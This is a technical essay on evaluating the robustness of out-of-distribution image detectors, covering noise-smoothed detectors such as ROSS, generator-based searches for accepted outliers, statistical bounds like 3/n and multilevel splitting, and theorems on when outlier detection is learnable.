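For σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.13. The shares and the percentiles have to be confidence limits, because a finite number of copies only gives estimates of them.

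The percentile bound is useless for the attacks in the tests above. A change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74. That is about 17 times ROSS's noise width, σ, so the upper limit is practically the highest score that any noisy copy could get. A change of half the noise width, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by less than a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file. For the larger attack to fall within half a noise width, σ would have to be about 3.5, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

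Stoica and colleagues claim no proven bound for ROSS, and its robustness has to be judged by experiment.

### How ROSS uses the spread

The spread serves as extra evidence because noise tends to change the scores of outliers more than those of inliers. ROSS first finds the value t that 95 percent of held-out inliers have medians below. With higher scores meaning more outlying, its final score is

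m if m ≥ t, and m − (λ/s) × (t − m) if m < t,

with λ = 0.05. Suppose that t = 2 and two images both have a median of 1. If the first has a spread of 0.05, its score falls to 0. If the second has a spread of 0.5, its score falls only to 0.9, so it still looks more like an outlier. Above t, the spread has no effect, because some outliers get high scores that hardly vary, and a reward for stability would make them look normal.

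Without any attack, and with GEN as the original score, adding the spread to the median raises the AUROC from 0.837 to 0.847 on CIFAR-10 but makes practically no difference on the larger problems, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over six outlier datasets. Score-lowering attacks disguise outliers as inliers, and score-raising attacks do the reverse. The detector fDBD estimates how far an image is from the boundaries between classes. PRO, an earlier method, scores each image after altering it in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence.

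| Detector | Score-lowering, 2/255 | Score-lowering, 8/255 | Score-raising, 2/255 | Score-raising, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.569 | 0.035 | 0.720 | 0.260 |
| GEN with ROSS | 0.788 | 0.543 | 0.788 | 0.569 |
| fDBD | 0.695 | 0.179 | 0.762 | 0.355 |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.749 | 0.196 | 0.827 | 0.541 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.810 | 0.588 | 0.810 | 0.591 |

PRO helps mainly against attacks that raise scores, while ROSS does about equally well against attacks that raise or lower them. Under the larger attack, however, ROSS is only slightly better than chance. With fDBD as the original score, it accepts 82 percent of the disguised outliers at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of inliers. On CIFAR-100, no version of ROSS reaches 0.45 against either attack at 8/255. ATD's results at this radius were much higher, although on different outlier datasets. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that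 adversarially trained detectors may still be better against strong attacks. ROSS has the advantage of needing no retraining, and it takes only about 1.2 times as long per image on a graphics card, which can process the copies together.

More noise makes the detector more robust but worse at detection when there is no attack. With GEN as the original score, a noise width of 0.025 gives an AUROC of 0.912 without an attack and 0.189 under the score-lowering attack at 8/255. A width of 0.25 gives 0.588 and 0.505.

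These attacks follow the gradient of the original score instead of the gradient of ROSS, which is similar to the mistake in the tests of OSAD. Stoica and colleagues argue that attacking the original score is more effective because noise of this size makes the gradient of ROSS less precise. In one experiment they attacked ROSS directly, using five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255, and its AUROC was about 3 points higher than under the usual attack. That supports their view, but a single short experiment doesn't rule out a better attack.

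A tester who searches ROSS through a generator must also account for its random noise, which gives the same image a slightly different score each time. Keeping the lowest of 2,000 scores would partly select for noise that happened to lower the score. The tester can avoid this by using the same 25 noise patterns throughout the search and scoring the final image again with fresh noise.

### Changes outside the ball

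GOOD (2020) did poorly in the affine search of Evaluation via Generation, but this is consistent with its proofs. Moving a white digit on a black wall by one pixel changes the values along the digit's edges by almost 1, which is nearly 100 times the radius of GOOD-80's guarantee.

Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem, because a large enough ball contains images that a good detector should accept. A ball of radius 0.8 around any image contains every image whose pixel values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, including low-contrast photographs of dogs, which a detector trained on CIFAR-10 should accept.

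A detector might withstand larger changes even without a guarantee, and Chen and colleagues tested this with corruptions that might occur in ordinary use. They made 75 versions of each outlier, using 15 types of corruption at five strengths, and kept the one with the lowest score. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, ATOM accepted 32.3 percent of unaltered outliers, 38.7 percent after small pixel changes and 93.2 percent after corruptions. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, it accepted 25.3 percent after corruptions, compared with 56.3 percent for Outlier Exposure. Most of this improvement over Outlier Exposure came from training on difficult outliers, since the version trained without attacks accepted 30.6 percent. Training against small pixel changes gave little protection against corruptions on either dataset, and it also gave ATOM little protection in the GAN search of Evaluation via Generation.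 Stoica and colleagues leave changes made by generative models to future work.

Some guarantees cover larger changes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites methods that extend smoothing to rotations and translations. The percentile argument can also apply to a detector that uses rotations. Suppose the detector rotates each input by 25 random angles, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and takes the median score. If an attacker first rotates the image by 5 degrees, the random angles are centred on 5 degrees instead of 0. Ignoring the effects of blank corners and resampling, the median can then move at most to the 69th percentile, even though the rotated image may lie far outside any small ball around the original.

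This works because a detector can rotate an image further without needing the angle of any earlier rotation. It can't take a random step in a generator's latent space, because it receives only the image g(z) and not the code z. A tester has z and could compute the median of f(g(z + noise)), and the percentile bound would hold for that median. But the bound would apply to a smoothed detector that exists only in the test, since the deployed detector has no code to add noise to.

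## What can be claimed when a search finds nothing

Unlike a proof, which covers every input in a stated set, a search covers only the images it generates. Suppose a tester searches a generator of house numbers and the detector rejects every image. No detector in Evaluation via Generation did this at the common threshold, but a better one might. How the tester drew the images determines what they can then claim.

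### The 3/n bound

Let p be the share of a generator's ordinary images that the detector accepts. If the tester draws n codes independently, the detector rejects all n images with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the detector rejects all n random images, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the fraction of such images it accepts is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. The bound is 0.06 percent for 5,000 images and 0.00003 percent for ten million. If the detector accepts one of the n images, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

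The bound holds for any detector and any number of latent coordinates, but the tester has to choose the detector before drawing the images. Suppose that 20 detectors each accept 3/n of the generator's images, and the tester draws n new images for each. Each detector has a 5 percent chance of accepting none of its n images, so the chance that at least one detector accepts none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A tester who reports only the best of 20 detectors needs a bound of about 6/n.

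The tester can choose the threshold after seeing the scores. If it lies just below the lowest of the n scores, the accepted share is still at most 3/n with 95 percent confidence, but the detector rejects more inliers.

### Why chain samples need a correction

A test with 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps each scores ten million images. If the detector rejects them all, the tester cannot use ten million as the sample size n, because successive states of a chain are not independent.

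The preference for low scores alone does not invalidate the bound. Every accepted image has a lower score than every rejected one, so if the search reweights the generator's own distribution of codes, as it does on StyleGAN2's sphere, accepted images have at least as large a share of the adversarial distribution as of the generator's ordinary output. If the detector rejected n independent samples from the adversarial distribution, p would therefore be at most 3/n, and probably much smaller. But samples from real chains are not independent, and the chains may not have mixed.

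The 5,000 starting codes are independent random draws, though, so they put an upper bound of 0.06 percent on p. The chains are also independent of one another, so the probability that another chain of the same kind would find an accepted image is also at most 0.06 percent. Ten million random draws would lower the bound on p by a factor of 2,000, but they would be worse than the chains at finding a small valley with long slopes.

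When the chains do find accepted images, the share of accepted states usually overstates p. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each sample z_i the weight

w_i = exp(f(g(z_i))/T),

which cancels the preference for low scores. The estimate of p is the total weight of the accepted samples divided by the total weight of all samples.

In the earlier landscape, a valley with a score of −1 fills 1 percent of the latent space and every other code scores 4. At T = 1, about 600 of 1,000 independent samples lie in the valley. Each of these has a weight of e⁻¹ and each of the other 400 has a weight of e⁴, so the estimate of the valley's share is 221/(221 + 21,839), or 1.0 percent. At T = 0.5, only four or five of the 1,000 samples are expected to lie outside the valley, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how many do. It is 2.2 percent if there are two and 0.6 percent if there are eight.

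The weights also cannot correct for a valley that no chain visited. Importance sampling is known to work poorly in many dimensions, which is why *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a different method.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate the probability that a random input makes a network violate a given property. Their method, multilevel splitting, breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. For an outlier detector, the violation would be an accepted outlier.

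1. Draw N random codes and score their images.
2. Set a level so that 10 percent of the scores lie below it. If this level would be lower than the threshold η, use η instead.
3. Discard the codes that score above the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N codes again.
4. Move each copy by M Metropolis-Hastings steps, refusing any move to a score above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new codes until the level reaches η.
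6. Multiply the shares of codes that passed each level.

If five levels each keep 10 percent of the codes and 40 percent of the last set score below η, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million.

Webb and colleagues mostly used N = 10,000 and up to 1,000 steps per copy. With 1,000 steps, splitting would take 50 million detector runs in this example, whereas 2.5 million random draws would contain about ten accepted images. Splitting is worthwhile for rarer failures. If p were one in ten billion, splitting would take about 90 million runs, while random sampling would need 100 billion draws to find ten accepted images.

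One experiment used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network can be violated by some input and that the other 328 always hold. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Ten billion random draws per property missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes, compared with three seconds for splitting.

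The estimate is unbiased only if the chains in step 4 sample perfectly. In practice each copy starts at a survivor and takes time to move away, and the chains needed more steps on CIFAR-10 images than on MNIST digits for similar accuracy. Splitting can also miss a valley. If the valley and its slopes take up one millionth of the latent space, there is a 99 percent chance that none of the 10,000 initial codes lies there. The estimate then leaves the valley out unless a chain moves into it while the level is still high.

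When there are no failures, the level never reaches η. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the search when the running estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum, and report a probability of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. They note that this result does not rule out failures, and that their method may be unsuitable when an adversary chooses the inputs.

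### Not found, rare or absent

A tester who has found no accepted outlier could mean any of three things by calling the detector robust.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no accepted outlier | a record of the search | a better search finds one |
| The detector accepts at most a share p of this generator's images | independent draws, weighted samples or splitting | an attacker finds one of the exceptions, or the outliers come from another source |
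| The detector accepts no outlier in a stated set | a proof or an exhaustive check | the outliers come from outside the set |

If a system received a million outliers a day from the same source as the test images, a p of 0.00003 percent would mean that it accepted about one every three days. A low p offers little reassurance against an attacker, who needs only one accepted image and can reuse it.

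A search can prove that the detector rejects all of the generator's images if the score is known to change slowly. Suppose the tester can prove that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance in latent space, and scores a grid that has a point within distance r of every code. The proof succeeds if every score on the grid exceeds η + L × r. With five coordinates between 0 and 1, a grid of 20 values per coordinate has 3.2 million points and r = 0.056. With 64 coordinates, even two values per coordinate make 2⁶⁴ points, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. A proof is therefore conceivable for the affine model but not for StyleGAN2. Even for the affine model, the smallest L the tester can prove for a deep network may be too large to be useful.

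### Do accepted outliers have to exist?

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, argue that detectors based on a classifier's features almost inevitably accept some outliers, because the classifier discards so much of the image. ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, reduces 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values to 512 features. There are 2^1,204,224 possible images at 8 bits per pixel value, but at most 2^16,384 feature vectors at 32 bits per feature. On average, at least 2^1,187,840 images share each feature vector, and a detector that uses only the features must give the same score to all images that share a vector.

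Such images are easy to construct for a single linear layer. Suppose an image has three pixels and the layer computes two features, x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to the image changes neither feature, so the images (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.8) both have the features (0.9, 1.0). The changes that don't affect a layer's output form its null space. For a linear layer with 150,528 inputs and 512 outputs, the null space has at least 150,016 dimensions, which is enough to make an inlier unrecognisable while keeping its pixel values within the allowed range.

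A deep network is not linear, so Liang and colleagues use a search. They start with an outlier, such as a chest X-ray, and follow the gradient to change it until its features match those of a chosen ImageNet photograph. The X-ray may change by a Euclidean distance of at most 5. Spread evenly over the image, this changes each pixel value by about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the image still looks like an X-ray. They did this for 1,000 photographs, and in most cases the average difference between the features was less than 0.1 percent of the largest feature.

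With the classifier's confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.50 when the search started from random noise, where larger changes were allowed, and between 0.63 and 0.65 when it started from X-rays and lung scans. These figures cover both ResNet-18 and a second network. A perfect match would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every outlier would have the score of an inlier. An attack that minimised the score directly might push the AUROC lower.

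The experiment is more convincing than the counting argument. Counting shows that some images share the same features, but those images could all be outliers, such as different patches of noise. Liang and colleagues conclude that outliers probably cover almost the whole feature space, but they assume that the network maps each outlier to a feature vector at random, which a trained network may not do. Compression alone cannot make a detector fail, since even a perfect detector reduces the image to a single score.

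How the detector uses the features also matters. Liang and colleagues note that their attack should not work on an autoencoder. If an X-ray has the same code as a photograph of a dog, the decoder produces the dog, and the reconstruction error is large. The attack did work on Glow, which keeps as many dimensions as the image has, but there the researchers matched the likelihood score itself.

The counting argument is even less informative about failures found through a generator. A latent code of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has at most 2^2,048 values, far fewer than the 2^16,384 possible feature vectors, so every generated image could have a different feature vector. The geometry leads to the same conclusion. The features of the generated images form a set of at most 64 dimensions in a 512-dimensional space. Two sets in this space generally do not intersect if their dimensions add up to less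 than 512, just as two curves in three-dimensional space usually do not meet. One would therefore expect house numbers to share exact features with inliers only if the inliers' features filled at least 448 dimensions.

A detector's low-score region normally has volume in feature space, so a 64-dimensional set can easily pass through it without an exact match. Whether it does depends on what the network has learned.

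### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy. When they used dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier was not trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

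Li and colleagues conclude that classifier-based detectors do not measure whether an image comes from another distribution. Confidence measures how certain the predicted label is, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are. For example, an ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes has an uncertain label but is still an inlier. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as inliers, confidence-type scores separated them from a difficult outlier set with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

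Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both inliers and outliers to estimate how much of the error is unavoidable. Even with features from a very large vision transformer, its AUROC on the same outlier set was below 0.95. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

A detector built without examples of the outliers has a further disadvantage, because its features can't be chosen to suit them. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the combinations of features that worked best for a given outlier set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in their example, the best combinations for one outlier set made the detector worse on others.

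### What the theorems assume

These experiments concern particular networks. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when any method can learn to detect outliers after training only on inliers. They consider a collection of possible cases, each with its own inlier and outlier distributions. The learner gets samples only from the inliers of one case. Detection is learnable if, as the number of samples grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest possible error at a rate that holds for every case in the collection.

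If the collection contains every possible case, detection is not learnable, because inliers and outliers may overlap. In the extreme case, they have the same distribution, and the best detector accepts everything if 10 percent of the inputs are outliers but rejects everything if 90 percent are. The learner's training data contains only inliers and is the same either way, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) also discussed the impossibility of detection when inliers and outliers overlap.

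Measuring performance by AUROC still requires an assumption about the outliers. For any continuous detector score, if the outliers are distributed like the inliers that score below the inlier median, the AUROC is only 0.25, where AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable, even if inliers and outliers never overlap, when the candidate detectors have a finite VC dimension and two further, easily met conditions hold. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the candidates can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way, and it is finite for typical neural networks of a fixed size.

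Garov and Chaudhuri show that allowing every possible detector does not help, even if the number of samples may depend on the case. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and the outliers may lie in any of them. If a share α of the inputs are outliers, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case. For α = 10 percent, this bound is 9 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent error of a detector that accepts every input.

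These results assume infinitely many possible inputs, whereas the number of digital images is finite. If inliers and outliers do not overlap, a learner can then accept the images it has seen and reject all others. It will never accept an outlier, but it is useless until it has seen nearly all the inliers.

More useful detectors need stronger assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that each of the following is sufficient if there is also no overlap.

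| Assumption | What the detector accepts | Accepted outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every inlier | inputs within τ of a training example | none |
| The density of the outliers changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | inputs within a small distance of a training example | few on average |
| The inliers have a density and fill a convex region | inputs in the convex hull of the training examples | none |

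The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains the training examples. If the assumption in the first or third row holds, a Markov chain cannot find a failure, however long it runs. Under the second row's assumption, a search could still find accepted outliers close to the training examples, though they are rare.

Even when outlier detection is learnable, it may require too many examples to be practical. Suppose the inliers fill a ball of radius 10τ evenly in d dimensions. The region around one training example covers at most 1/10^d of the ball, so a detector of the first kind needs at least 10^d/2 examples to accept half of the inliers. That is 50 examples in two dimensions and 5 × 10⁶³ in 64. Photographs may vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which would reduce the number. But nobody knows a suitable τ for photographs, and a husky and a wolf in the same pose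 may differ less in their pixels than two huskies do.

### When density is the right score

Another kind of assumption concerns how the outliers are distributed. By a classical result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible ranking of inputs is by the ratio

p_out(x) / p_in(x),

the density of the outliers divided by that of the inliers. For any share of wrongly rejected inliers, this score rejects the most outliers, so it also has the highest AUROC. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply this to outliers that are uniformly distributed. The numerator is then constant, the ratio is proportional to 1/p_in(x), and −log p_in(x) is an optimal score.

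This does not contradict Le Lan and Dinh, who showed that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee detection without further assumptions. Outliers that are uniform in x are not uniform in y = x², so the same outliers may satisfy the assumption in one set of coordinates and violate it in another. Järve and colleagues suspect that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding those coordinates would require knowing the outliers. Outliers that are uniform in pixel coordinates are nearly all noise.

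They therefore estimated the density of a ResNet-18's features instead. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and 0.731 with the two swapped. Even an optimal score can have a low AUROC if inliers and outliers overlap heavily.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse density model makes a better detector. The inliers are normally distributed around 0 and the outliers around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the correct inlier density, the score depends on the distance from 0, and the AUROC is 0.855. A model centred extremely far to the left fits the inliers terribly, but it ranks the inputs from left to right. Because the outliers happen to be centred to the right of the inliers, this ranking gives an AUROC of 0.921, the highest possible.

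### Restricting the outliers

Fang and colleagues conclude that researchers should design different detectors for different situations instead of looking for a universal one. They also consider the case where inputs are bounded and only finitely many inlier distributions are possible, such as a few standard datasets. They prove that detection is then learnable exactly when, for each inlier distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest inlier error and the lowest outlier error, whichever permitted outlier distribution occurs. They say this makes detection learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the inliers in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and standard tests have such favourable properties.

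A classifier can use knowledge about the outliers if it is trained with an extra class of example outliers, as in ATOM and RODEO. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like the inliers. They accept that this method works if the training outliers represent those that occur later, but they consider that unrealistic for self-driving cars, which keep meeting new kinds of object. This assumption is more realistic for a camera above a conveyor belt, because an engineer may be able to list nearly everything that could fall onto the belt.

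### A defensible claim

A claim that a detector is robust must therefore specify both the outliers and the test. The following made-up example contains the necessary parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Detector | a particular trained network and its score, fixed before the test |
| Outlier family | house numbers, in any colour and style that the generator can produce |
| Generator | StyleGAN2 trained on SVHN, with codes drawn evenly from the sphere |
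| Threshold | set on held-out inliers, and found to reject 5 percent of 10,000 other CIFAR-10 images |
| Search budget | one million independent images, then 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps at T = 1 |
| Error rate | no accepted images, so at most three in a million of the generator's images at 95 percent confidence |

The error rate comes from the independent images. The chain results are worth reporting separately, because they show that a targeted search of a stated size also found nothing. The threshold is also uncertain, because 10,000 inliers determine the rejection rate only to within about 0.4 percentage points. The tester should also have people look at a random sample of the images, because if they are only noise, the test doesn't show whether the detector rejects house numbers. If an engineer retrains the detector on images from the test, the tester has to draw new ones.
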